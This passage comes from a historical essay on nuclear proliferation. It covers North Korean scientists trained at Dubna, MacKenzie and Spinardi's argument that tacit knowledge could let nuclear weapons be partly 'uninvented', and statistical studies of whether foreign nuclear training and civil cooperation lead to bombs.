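For most of their first decade, people who came back from Dubna had no reactor to work with. The Soviet Union agreed in September 1959 to supply a small research reactor, a radiochemical laboratory and a particle accelerator for a new centre at Yongbyon, about 90 kilometres from Pyongyang. Woo, drawing on reports by Soviet engineers, describes about 1,000 North Koreans working on a site where pits flooded, timber ran short, and geologists without a drilling rig had to dig a well by hand. The centre opened only partially in September 1965.

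North Korean staff gained years of practice at the reactor that a physics laboratory abroad could not offer. Robert Collins writes that the reactor was operating normally by 1967 and that North Korea produced its first gram of plutonium in 1975. The plutonium almost certainly came from this reactor, the only one in the country that could have made it. People who had studied radiochemistry at Dubna may have helped separate it, but nobody has identified the chemists who did the work.

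A gram was far too little for a bomb. The plutonium for weapons came from a second, larger reactor that North Korea finished in 1986. Robert Collins says the Soviet Union gave substantial help with it. But Szalontai and Radchenko, in *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2006 collection of essays and documents from Russian and Hungarian archives, found that Moscow refused repeated requests for a nuclear power plant in the 1960s and 1970s, partly because it distrusted Kim Il Sung, so the North Koreans had to build a reactor with their own resources. The archival evidence is stronger. The accounts would be easier to reconcile if the reactor parts that So Sang Guk obtained through his Soviet contacts went into this reactor, but that is a guess.

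The reactor's design was probably British. In 1994 a North Korean general showed an American visitor, Robert Alvarez, round the building, which held a small version of a British power reactor of the 1950s. The general said North Korea had chosen the type partly because all its important design features had been public since Atoms for Peace. Szalontai classes it as a Soviet type, but the general was better placed to know. The reactor also suited a country without foreign partners because it used graphite and natural uranium, which North Korea could mine. The reactors that the Soviet Union was building in Eastern Europe needed enriched fuel from Moscow.

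Published documents helped the North Koreans much more than they had helped the British laser builders. But the North Koreans who read them had about twenty years of experience with the Soviet reactor and were copying a mature technology. By the mid-1980s Yongbyon also had a college of physics, after the government moved elite courses there from Pyongyang, so students could learn beside the people who ran the plants.

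North Korea's bomb designers also needed weapon-specific knowledge that Dubna did not teach. They appear to have acquired it through years of tests at home, as engineers in France and India did. According to Robert Collins, North Korea carried out 130 tests of high explosives near Yongbyon between 1983 and 1993.

In the 1990s Jon Pyong Ho arranged for A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, to provide North Korea with centrifuge technology, which gave it a second route to fissile material. This does little to explain the first test, in 2006, because that device almost certainly used plutonium. Khan's help mattered later, when North Korea built enrichment plants.

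### Did North Korea send the students to learn how to build a bomb?

Woo argues that the early programme had economic aims. He studied North Korean newspapers and scientific journals and Soviet archives, and found officials and physicists who hoped that isotopes and atomic power would help industry. In 1958 more than 120,000 people visited a Soviet exhibition on peaceful atomic energy in Pyongyang. A delegation that asked Moscow for help that year wanted to know how North Korea could make sensible use of atomic energy, and whether Soviet experts thought a power plant would be suitable.

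Interest then faded as money ran short. The government's list of goals for 1961–1967 put the reactor after many power stations and factories. In 1962 North Korean officials asked the Soviet Union to delay shipping nuclear equipment from 1963 to 1965, although the reactor made up less than 5% of the supplies due in 1963. Woo found no record that Kim Il Sung visited Yongbyon in these years.

A secret weapons plan would not have appeared in newspapers or in correspondence about building materials, so Woo's sources cannot rule one out. The requests for delay are better evidence against one, because a government in a hurry to build a bomb is unlikely to have asked its supplier to deliver the reactor two years late.

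Szalontai and Radchenko argue that North Korea took an early interest in nuclear weapons. In August 1962 the Soviet ambassador told North Korea's foreign minister, Pak Song Ch'ol, about a proposed treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Pak objected that the Americans had a large stockpile while "we are to be forbidden even to think about the manufacture of nuclear weapons". When a Soviet specialist warned that the North Korean economy could not cope with making such weapons, his hosts replied that workers would agree to work unpaid for several years.

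By 1963 Soviet officials were worried enough to tell their specialists in North Korea not to reveal more than they had to. At that stage they mostly feared that information and uranium would reach China. In 1976 two North Korean diplomats falsely told Hungarian colleagues that their country already had nuclear missiles. In 1979 Hungarian diplomats concluded that North Korea was secretly planning to make nuclear weapons.

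These documents show some officials wanted a bomb, but Pak may have been speaking mainly for China, and Radchenko admits that Soviet diplomats could not tell whether such remarks reflected policy. In September 1962 Kim Il Sung himself advised an East German delegation to be patient and build up economic wealth. Szalontai thinks the leadership eventually wanted the programme to serve both energy and weapons. *북한 핵프로그램의 시작과 성장* ("The beginning and growth of North Korea's nuclear programme") also describes a shift from energy towards weapons, and dates serious interest in weapons to the early 1960s.

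The first students left for Dubna in 1956, but almost all of this evidence dates from 1962 or later. One South Korean analyst told Greenlees that, according to Russian intelligence files, Kim Il Sung asked Moscow for nuclear missiles soon after the Korean War. But asking for finished weapons is different from sending students to learn how to make them. Woo writes in *Beyond When and Why* that nobody knows when the weapons programme began, and lists suggested dates from 1950 to 1979. On present evidence, the first students probably went for science and energy, while those who left in the late 1970s or afterwards may well have gone with a bomb in mind.

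The students' purpose made little practical difference to the host. A radiochemist learned the same separations whatever the purpose, and the government at home could change its plans after the training ended. If JINR had asked every applicant in 1956 whether they intended to work on weapons, all of them might have truthfully said no.

### Fifty years from the first students to the first test

A physicist who arrived at Dubna in 1956 aged 25 would have been 75 at the time of North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. Few of the first students can have worked on the device. If Dubna contributed to it, it did so mostly through the people these students taught and the laboratories they helped to staff. One of the few known scientists whose career could have spanned most of those fifty years is So Sang Guk, who was in his late sixties in 2006.

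North Korea is therefore the strongest case for the view that skill persists. The country kept its general nuclear competence through at least two generations, a famine and the collapse of its main supplier, because universities kept teaching and people kept practising at the plants. The government also controlled where scientists worked. Robert Collins, who interviews North Koreans who have escaped to the South, says the ruling party selects future nuclear scientists at school and assigns them to jobs for life. Unlike the many foreign researchers in American laboratories who planned to stay there, North Korean scientists could not choose to settle abroad, so the state lost fewer of the people it had trained.

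North Korea is also the weakest case for tracing the effect of the training. In China, colleagues recorded what Zhou Guangzhao did for the bomb after Dubna. For North Korea, nobody has publicly traced even one person from a Dubna laboratory to a known task in the weapons programme. The persistence of skill in North Korea does not show that it came from Dubna either, because the country's universities and plants also drew on Do Sang-rok's education in Tokyo, the Moscow institutes, the Soviet reactor and published British designs.

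Without Dubna, North Korea would probably have found it harder to staff its laboratories in the 1960s. Any resulting delay might have been small by 2006, since the country had been training its own nuclear scientists for decades. Losing the Yongbyon research reactor would probably have set the country back more, because it was the only place there where staff could learn to run a reactor before they built one.

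### Suspension from JINR and expansion at Yongbyon

JINR's charter reserves the institute's results for peaceful purposes. According to JINR's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)*, a notice on its website, representatives of the member governments suspended North Korea on 20 and 21 November 2015 for failing to comply with the charter. North Korea had carried out its first nuclear test more than nine years earlier. The last North Korean specialists had left by 31 March 2015. JINR then broke off all contact with North Korean researchers, and in December it informed the UN Security Council, which had asked about the matter. In August 2026 the notice still described the membership as suspended. North Korea can return only if it meets the charter's requirements.

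No reliable recent count of North Korea's nuclear workforce exists. Robert Collins cites a 2010 estimate of 6,000 people. Ritsumeikan University's *North Korea Watch* gives 10,000, including 200 key developers, 3,000 experts and 6,000 technical workers. The difference may not reflect growth, because the lower estimate may leave out some groups counted in the higher one.

In September 2026 the IAEA reported a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. North Korea had also begun operating an enlarged annex at Kangson, its other known enrichment site, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the original Yongbyon plant was extended between mid-September and late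 October. On 3 December, Zwirko's *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (2026) described another large building under construction beside the main reactor, probably in response to Kim Jong Un's call for more nuclear material.

The IAEA has had no access to North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and published photographs, so it cannot judge how skilled the staff are or how well the centrifuges run. But the government evidently expects to find enough people to operate the new plants. Excluding North Koreans from Dubna has not stopped the programme from growing, more than eleven years after the last of them left.

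## Can nuclear weapons be uninvented? The argument since 1995

North Korea kept its nuclear skills for fifty years because its universities kept teaching and its plants kept running. A country that stopped both might lose those skills even if it kept every document. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this idea to the whole world, arguing that if everybody stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the weapons would be partly uninvented.

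Most experts believed that nuclear weapons could not be uninvented. A group of Harvard scholars had compared the bomb to the discovery of fire and concluded that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished."

The two sociologists argued that explicit knowledge is almost impossible to lose once many people have copied it, but that tacit knowledge disappears when the people who have it die without teaching anyone, as happened with flint toolmaking in industrial societies. Archaeologists have since taught themselves to make such tools by trial and error, but they cannot be sure that Stone Age people used the same technique. The sociologists concluded that if building a bomb also depends on tacit knowledge, a government that wanted one after a break of perhaps two generations would have to reinvent it, because copying the old diagrams, or even the old weapons, would not be enough.

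The same summer, fifty years after Hiroshima, they presented the idea in The Independent, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The newspaper introduced the article by stating flatly that it is wrong to think nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. The academic version is more careful and covers only what would follow from a long break, not whether one is likely or desirable.

Their premise is that much of the knowledge a bomb programme needs exists only in people. They support it with evidence from Los Alamos, interviews with weapon designers, and the history of later programmes. The worry about scientists who train abroad rests on the same premise.

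### The underestimate at Los Alamos

In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, wrote that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned a laboratory for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

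MacKenzie and Spinardi stress that the scientists at Los Alamos already knew most of the physics. In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures on the idea of the bomb and much of the nuclear physics behind it. If that knowledge had been nearly enough to build a bomb, little work should have remained.

Some of the extra work came from a gap in the physics. In the spring of 1944 the staff found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied before, and in July they abandoned their planned design for a plutonium bomb. But many of the hardest problems were practical. The physicists had assumed the army or navy could supply some of the hardware, but they had to design and test it themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists who were used to handling very small samples. In 18 months of research they used more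 than 20,000 explosive castings in tests and rejected many more.

A large staff does not prove that the work depended on tacit knowledge, because a job can need many people even if all the knowledge it requires could be written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists may simply have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They doubt this, but admit that historians of the project had not studied the question closely. Part of the growth in staff also came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos.

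### What the weapon designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, almost all of them from Los Alamos and Livermore. They asked only about unclassified matters. They began with well-known people and then approached those people's contacts, so senior staff were overrepresented.

By then designers relied on computer programs, called codes, that were between 100,000 and a million lines long. They did not trust the codes alone. One interviewee thought the codes explained at best 95% of what happened in an explosion, and sometimes only 50%. Designers were pleased if the energy a weapon released was within 25% of their prediction. They adjusted the codes after each test, and even when a prediction was correct, they did not always know why.

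Designers filled the gaps with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. One designer had tried to put all of this into a secret textbook but could not, because the subject was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned by working beside senior colleagues, who also reviewed their proposals. At Livermore, perhaps one proposal in twenty led to a nuclear test, and the reviews could make grown men cry.

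A new designer who knew the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and up to ten to be fully trained. Two interviewees estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another said about seventy. The first two put the peak at eighty, around 1976. Dennis later wrote that the country had only fifty even at the height of the Cold War, well below that peak.

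These training times are a poor guide to what a first bomb requires. The Manhattan Project built one in three years and France in about five, so neither could have waited ten years for a fully trained designer. The training times are a better guide to maintaining a modern arsenal, because most of the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, efficient weapons that a small change could ruin. One of them said that much of the physics of nuclear weapons is "quite forgiving", and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the need for judgement is more debatable in larger, simpler designs.

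The designers also had a reason to exaggerate the importance of judgement. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the need for judgement that only testing could develop was a good argument both against a ban and for keeping their jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban agreed that tacit knowledge mattered, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their codes. The reply is reasonable, but all these people worked for the same few institutions and may have shared a high opinion of their colleagues' abilities.

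Production workers, like designers, had skills that were hard to write down. Staff who made parts for one warhead judged by eye whether a metal surface was clean, because no instrument they tried did it as well. In the late 1980s Livermore received 150 to 200 enquiries a month for each type of weapon about parts with nicks or scratches, and its designers had to decide whether the damage mattered. In 1987 the laboratory told Congress that documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee that a factory could reproduce a weapon. Dennis also counts machinists and assembly workers among those with essential tacit knowledge. A country that kept its fifty designers but lost its machinists might be unable to build the weapons they designed.

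### How long each programme took

The historical part of the argument compares the countries that had tested a nuclear device by 1995. The dates below are MacKenzie and Spinardi's.

| | Start and first test | Years | Contact with earlier weapon designers | First atomic test to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 | None existed | 7 years |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 | None | 4 years |
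| Britain | 1947–1952 | 5 | About twenty veterans of Los Alamos | 5 years |
| France | 1955–1960 | 5 | None known | 8 years |
| China | About 1955–1964 | About 9 | Lectures by Soviet specialists | 3 years |
| India | About 1964–1974 | About 10 | Unclear | No hydrogen bomb by 1995 |

All the later programmes took longer than the first, although their scientists knew that a bomb would work and could read the official American account, the Smyth Report. MacKenzie and Spinardi see this as a sign that each country had to reinvent much of the technology. But none of these countries had the wartime resources of the United States, which might explain the difference just as well.

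MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to infer from such figures how many years it takes to design a bomb. Each of these countries had to produce its own fissile material while it designed the weapon, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Only Livermore could draw on an existing stock. The time also depends on how urgently a government wants the bomb, how much it spends, and which skills and equipment it has at the start.

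The starting dates are also open to argument. India's time falls to less than seven years if we count from the start of serious work on a device, and Britain's five years is closer to six. With changes of that size, the order of the slower countries means little.

In the last column, by contrast, the Soviet Union, Britain and China all moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, and only France was slower. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter less at this stage, partly because their interviewees had more confidence in the codes for the hydrogen part of a weapon. They also note that political opposition and doubts about early designs had delayed the Americans, and that there is a dispute over whether the first Soviet and British tests in this column were true hydrogen bombs.

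The faster second step may instead show how much skill each country had gained from the first, as it seems to in China's case.

### Skill that each country developed at home

Most of the successful programmes in the table developed weapon-specific skill again for themselves, although the 1995 article could easily be read as showing that such skill spreads when people move between countries. Only Britain's programme clearly had sustained contact with people who had already designed a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi counted China as having had no such contact. Their count leaves out the Soviet lectures of 1958, but even after those lectures the Chinese had to do most of the design work themselves.

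This limits what training abroad can explain. Carrigan used MacKenzie and Spinardi's definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge to argue for watching foreign trainees, but their history only partly supports her argument. Trainees brought home mostly general nuclear competence, which enabled them to learn the rest.

J. W. de Villiers, who had trained at Argonne and later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board, gave a similar account of his own country's experience. In a 1993 article that MacKenzie and Spinardi cite, he and two co-authors wrote that foreign cooperation on nuclear power had not directly aided the weapons programme but had made South Africa's engineers and scientists more competent. He had some motive for saying this, since a stronger statement would have embarrassed his former hosts, but his account fits the other cases.

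It is harder to establish how much of this general competence carries over into weapon design. Reactor and weapon designers both study how neutrons behave in fissile material, so MacKenzie and Spinardi expected reactor experience to help considerably. They were surprised to find no evidence of this in the histories they knew, and suggested this was because countries had usually developed reactors and weapons at the same time, with different people. India provides some of the missing evidence, because its scientists also used the calculations for the Purnima reactor in their work on the bomb, but they had built that reactor partly with a bomb in mind.

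The repeated reinvention of the bomb supports the claim that a country cannot just copy one, but it also counts against the idea that nuclear weapons can be uninvented. Country after country succeeded, most of them without a teacher and within about ten years, and their first tests worked. A capable state that wanted the bomb back after a long break would probably succeed too, though the break would delay it by an unknown number of years.

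### A design without a bomb

The Nth Country Experiment, in which three physicists designed a bomb from unclassified sources, shows how little secret or tacit knowledge the design stage required. Livermore began the experiment in the spring of 1964, a few months before China's first test, to find out what the next country that wanted a bomb could do. According to documents quoted by Nautilus, the physicists were to aim for a weapon that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations."

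They finished within three years. The National Security Archive, which has published the declassified records, reports that one participant described the work as a do-it-yourself project. The result was not a complete surprise, since a newspaper had reported in 1946 that a high-school physics teacher had used the Smyth Report to work out the size of an atomic bomb.

The experiment is a reasonable test of what a young physicist could do after returning from study abroad, since the three participants had good general training and no experience with weapons. But nobody built their bomb, so they never had to solve manufacturing problems, such as working out why a casting kept cracking.

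Pakistan had the opposite problem. According to American officials, China gave it a design that had worked in a 1966 test, yet Pakistan's engineers reportedly needed several years to master it. One official said that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try."

MacKenzie and Spinardi treat Pakistan as an important case because it seems to separate having a proven design from having the skill to make it. However, one of their sources privately doubted the story. The reported dates also differ slightly. According to the Wilson Center, the CIA acquired information in the late 1970s that suggested, and later confirmed, that China had supplied weapons design information, whereas the newspaper report that Dennis used dates the blueprints to 1982. China may have helped more than once, which would explain the difference.

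Even if the story is true, it is hard to say how much the design helped. "Several years" might be as long as France needed without a design, or much less. Pakistan was also building an enrichment industry at the time, so its engineers may have had other reasons not to finish sooner.

### Why a second invention might be easier

After a long break, governments would still have the important advantage of knowing that nuclear weapons are possible. Before 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was practical enough to justify an effort on the American scale. Hiroshima convinced Stalin, and Britain's first test later encouraged the French. Later programmes also knew that both plutonium and enriched uranium would work, so they could save money by concentrating on one of them. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people are unlikely to forget any of this.

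Much of the necessary skill would also survive outside the weapons laboratories. A country with nuclear power could have people who knew how to handle, purify and machine fissile materials. Explosives specialists work on anti-tank weapons, in mining and in making industrial diamonds. James Tuck, for instance, had worked on armour-piercing weapons in Britain before he went to Los Alamos. A world that gave up nuclear weapons would keep many of these skills unless it also gave up nuclear power and a good part of conventional weaponry.

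Black-boxing reduces the need for some skills. During the war, a group of women at Los Alamos, many of them scientists' wives, spent weeks doing calculations on hand-operated machines. By 1995 anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, along with commercial versions of programs the laboratories had written.

MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that Iraq bought a great deal of modern equipment before 1991 but still lacked enough skilled people to finish a bomb. They add that operating modern machines also takes tacit knowledge, though they admit this is no obstacle if any physics or engineering graduate can be expected to have it. Computers have become vastly faster since 1995, which weakens this part of their argument. The practical work of casting, machining and testing has probably changed less, because better simulations do not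 give anyone experience with plutonium.

A government or terrorist group might also settle for a much cruder weapon. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, warned that a few people with stolen fissile material could build one with ordinary equipment. Edward Teller dismissed the idea that anyone could secretly develop a nuclear explosive in a garage. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, stressing that such a group would need expertise in several fields and that written instructions would not keep beginners from running into problems.

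MacKenzie and Spinardi cannot rule this route out, since nobody is known to have tried it. Their historical evidence does not help much, because it comes from governments that wanted reliable weapons and could afford to be thorough. Fissile material was so expensive that it made little sense for these governments to risk wasting it by saving money on the design. South Africa may be an exception, since it chose the simpler of the two wartime designs, but little is known about how hard its engineers found the work. The history of national programmes would be a poor guide to how much skill someone would need if they could buy or steal the material.

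### Delay instead of disappearance

Given these objections, MacKenzie and Spinardi do not claim that lost skill would be enough to get rid of nuclear weapons. Governments would also have to control fissile material strictly and come to believe that they were safer without the bomb. The loss of skill would slow any country that tried to rebuild its arsenal, giving others a better chance of noticing in time.

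Dennis reaches a similar conclusion about countries that have never had the bomb. He calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to try diplomacy or economic pressure. He does not estimate the delay, and the programme lengths above do not provide an estimate.

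A country that had given up its nuclear weapons might want to keep the skill to make them. Some supporters of disarmament argue that states could still deter one another if each could rebuild its weapons in a crisis. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle* quotes the analyst Christopher Ford's warning that weapon design can be very hard to relearn after a long break. A government that relied on being able to rebuild, and took this warning seriously, would have good reason to keep its designers in practice. Nuclear weapons would then not be uninvented, even if they were all dismantled, because the skill to make them would survive.

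In Ritchie's more recent account, *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), loss of skill is only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. Ritchie treats a country's nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. A state has to take the whole system apart, change how people think and talk about nuclear weapons, and set up new ways of overseeing the process. This demands more than waiting for designers to retire, but it deals better with Ford's problem, since laboratories that stay open can go on training successors.

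### Losing skill without disarming

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the nuclear powers might accidentally lose some of their skill while keeping their weapons. The United States briefly experienced this when it stopped testing for three years from 1958. Older interviewees remembered that people came to trust the codes more during the pause, especially the younger staff after some of their seniors had left. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which raised doubts about many weapons in the stockpile.

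By the time of the 1995 article, the United States, Britain and Russia had all stopped testing again. In 1993, for the fiftieth anniversary of Los Alamos, 22 leading current and former staff discussed the laboratory's future. Several feared that designers without test data would be too willing to approve new or modified weapons. One suggested that if testing was over, the United States should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons, and no objection appears in the published discussion.

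The last American test before this pause took place in September 1992. A designer who was 30 then would be 64 now, so most of those who learned their judgement from nuclear tests have retired or soon will. Their successors have kept working on weapons, maintaining old warheads and running simulations, with experienced colleagues to ask for many years. Their experience can show how well judgement survives without nuclear tests, but a pause in testing is a much milder interruption than the two generations without any weapons work that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

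## What studies of many countries find about training and proliferation

Histories of nuclear training usually start with a country that built a bomb and trace where its scientists had studied. This approach cannot show how often training leads to a weapon, because it leaves out the many countries that sent students to the same schools and never built a bomb. China, India and North Korea all sent scientists abroad and built bombs, so each seems to confirm that training spreads weapons when those other countries are left out.

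### How many of the countries that sent students built a bomb

Attendance at the American school at Argonne gives a rough estimate of how often countries that sent people for nuclear training pursued weapons. GAO lists 44 countries that sent people there between 1955 and 1960. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) lists 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, counting those where senior officials decided to build them or that took some comparable step. Thirteen of the 44 countries (about 30%) are on Miller's list, and five (11%) acquired nuclear weapons: France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. France cannot have got the idea from Argonne, because its government committed itself to a bomb the year before the school opened.

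Of the 17 countries on Miller's list that pursued a bomb, 13 sent people to the school at Argonne and four did not (China, Libya, North Korea and Syria), while more than a hundred countries not on the list sent nobody. This comparison may overstate the danger of the training, because many of the countries that sent nobody were poor or still colonies, and could not have started a weapons programme whatever their students had learned. China and North Korea sent students to the Soviet Union, so at least 15 of the 17 had trained people abroad, but so had dozens of countries that did not pursue a bomb.

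The number of students a country sent to Argonne is a poor guide to whether it later pursued a bomb. Italy (35), Spain (34), Japan (30) and West Germany (27) sent the most, and none of them is on Miller's list. Among countries that did pursue a bomb, Pakistan sent 21, India and France 15 each, Israel nine and South Africa one. The absence of the top four from the list may be chance. If each had a 30% risk of pursuing a bomb, the chance that none of them did would still be about one in four. Italy, Japan and West Germany also had American protection, which gave them less reason to want a bomb.

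### Carrigan's pattern and the South African example

Carrigan looked at the countries that had built nuclear weapons or made significant progress towards them, and found that most had educated scientists at home, sent some of the first generation to foreign laboratories whose work might be relevant to weapons, and brought them back to build up the national programme. As the programme grew, it needed less foreign training. These countries almost never hired foreigners for important work, which was one reason she thought governments had worried too much about Soviet weapons scientists looking for jobs after 1991. She saw the pattern in Britain, France and China in the 1950s, and later in Pakistan, India, Iraq and Iran.

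South Africa is Carrigan's main example. In the 1950s it had scientists who understood the theory but had never built or run a nuclear programme. Some of those who went abroad worked beside veterans of the Manhattan Project. Waldo Stumpf, a former head of the country's Atomic Energy Board, told her that a number of students went overseas in the early 1960s, mostly for general postgraduate training, and that a few had postings at nuclear facilities. The board sent Stumpf to Karlsruhe in West Germany, where he worked on a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more plutonium than it uses.

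GAO counts only 11 South Africans at Argonne's school and the institute that replaced it, and five at the Oak Ridge reactor school. If the five laboratory heads Carrigan mentions all took the Argonne courses, nearly half of the 11 went on to run a laboratory, but some of the five may have gone to Argonne as researchers instead. GAO also found that Argonne alumni had held two of the most important nuclear posts in South Africa, director-general of the Atomic Energy Board and general manager of the state's Uranium Enrichment Corporation.

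South Africa made its bombs from enriched uranium, so the second post was close to the weapons programme. But the courses at the Argonne institute that GAO considered useful for weapons covered reactor metals and reprocessing, not enrichment. The Oak Ridge school did cover enrichment methods as part of a general reactor course. South Africa's example shows that a few well-chosen trainees can end up running a national programme, but not that they learned abroad how to make the material for a bomb.

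Carrigan's claim about foreigners is right if it refers to permanent staff, but some successful programmes did rely on foreign experts. The Soviet Union employed Germans after the war, China had Soviet advisers, and Israel built its reactor and reprocessing plant with French help.

A more serious problem is that Carrigan chose countries because they had built nuclear weapons or come close. A country would also send students abroad and bring them home to build up a programme for nuclear power or medicine. To find out whether this pattern leads to weapons, researchers also have to study countries that followed it and did not build any.

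### What the statistical studies count

Several political scientists have used statistics to study whether nuclear help makes a country more likely to start a weapons programme. They typically record how much help each country had received by each year and whether it started a programme that year. They then compare countries that received more help with similar countries that received less, allowing for differences such as wealth, industry and dangerous neighbours.

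Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security.

The number of agreements is only a proxy for training, because an agreement might cover technology, materials or know-how. It may not be a good measure of cooperation either. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in the dataset signed nuclear power agreements but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003.

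Matthew Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) deals with a narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance: enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. According to Hymans's *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2011), Kroenig found that such help lets a country get much further towards a bomb than its general level of development would suggest, but did not make the same claim about ordinary civil cooperation. The training that most foreign students received at Argonne or Dubna would not count as sensitive assistance.

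Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which they call the most widely available source of nuclear help. According to Miller's summary, countries that received technical aid on the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. The study comes closer to measuring training, because the agency also pays for fellowships. But few of the fellowships were in the most sensitive subjects; GAO found only 65 in reprocessing from 1958 to 1976, in 11 host countries. In 1977 the agency limited fellowships in sensitive technologies to people from countries that accepted inspections of the facilities that would benefit.

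A 2007 study by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke comes closest to measuring skill. They gave each country a point for each of seven things it had. Four were kinds of specialists: metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear scientists and engineers, and experts in electronics or explosives. The other three were uranium deposits, electricity and the capacity to make nitric acid. Countries with more of these were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The score does not depend on where the specialists trained, so a physicist from the Trombay training school counts the same as one from Argonne.

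| | What the study counts | Does it measure training abroad? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civil cooperation agreements | No, though an agreement may include training | Cooperation goes with more weapons programmes and more bombs |
| Kroenig | Enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs | No | Sensitive help makes a bomb more likely |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical cooperation | Partly, because the IAEA funds fellowships | Fuel-cycle aid goes with more proliferation |
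| Jo and Gartzke | Specialists, uranium and industry | No, but it does cover skilled people | More capacity goes with more proliferation |
| Bleek | Civil nuclear assistance | No | No support for Fuhrmann or Kroenig |
| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | No | No clear effect |

In some of Philipp Bleek's 2010 models, countries that had received civil nuclear help were significantly less likely to acquire weapons, the opposite of Fuhrmann's result. Bleek did not believe that help could have this effect, and suspected that he had left out some other factor. Suppliers may, for example, prefer to help countries they trust not to build a bomb.

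Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and took it more seriously, arguing in *Stop Helping Me* that foreign assistance can hold a nuclear programme back. Suppliers often cannot or will not pass on the tacit knowledge that makes equipment useful. A country may also lack the organisation to learn from what it receives, and end up able to run a plant that foreigners built but not to design one. Between the 2010 draft and the published chapter, Montgomery changed the subtitle from "why" assistance impedes nuclear programmes to "when" it does, which is a more modest claim.

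China's experience supports part of this argument, because Soviet advisers who would not answer questions taught very little. But they seem to have wasted China's time more than they set its programme back, and they left some finished plants behind. Kroenig replies to Montgomery that if tacit knowledge is so important, governments have even more reason to fear help that includes it. This seems right when a supplier teaches patiently, but it would not apply to one that delivers a plant and leaves.

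### Why nuclear power programmes have rarely led to bombs

Miller used data from 1954 to 2000 to test whether countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to seek a bomb. Countries with a running power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25% for countries without one. Counting reactors under construction as well reverses the comparison, to 0.51% for countries with a reactor and 0.20% for those without. But the 0.51% represents only about four weapons programmes, so one doubtful case can change the result, such as Iran, where work on the power reactor had stopped when the weapons programme began.

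After allowing for wealth and industry, Miller estimated that a nuclear power programme raised the odds of pursuing a bomb by 40%, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A basic industrial capacity raised them about sevenfold. Among the countries that did pursue a bomb, four of the nine with a power programme got one, as did three of the eight without. Miller repeated the analysis with other researchers' lists of weapons programmes and again found no clear effect.

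With only 17 attempts to study, researchers could easily miss a real effect or find a false one. Miller notes that earlier statistical studies had found more than thirty factors that supposedly predict proliferation. They cannot all be important, so Fuhrmann's positive result and Bleek's negative one both deserve some caution.

Miller's result also applies less to training than it might seem, because the study left out research reactors such as India's CIRUS and North Korea's first reactor at Yongbyon. Miller excluded them deliberately, and remarks that testing whether nuclear know-how in general is associated with proliferation would be "close to tautological", because nobody can build a bomb without some of it. None of these studies answers the harder question of how much difference it makes to acquire that know-how abroad.

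Miller accepts that power programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also make it politically harder. Foreign companies supply the programmes, inspectors visit, and intelligence agencies know where to look. When Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan tried to import enrichment or reprocessing technology in the 1970s, the United States at least partly succeeded in blocking the sales or getting stricter safeguards. Countries with power reactors also have more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries were producing nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

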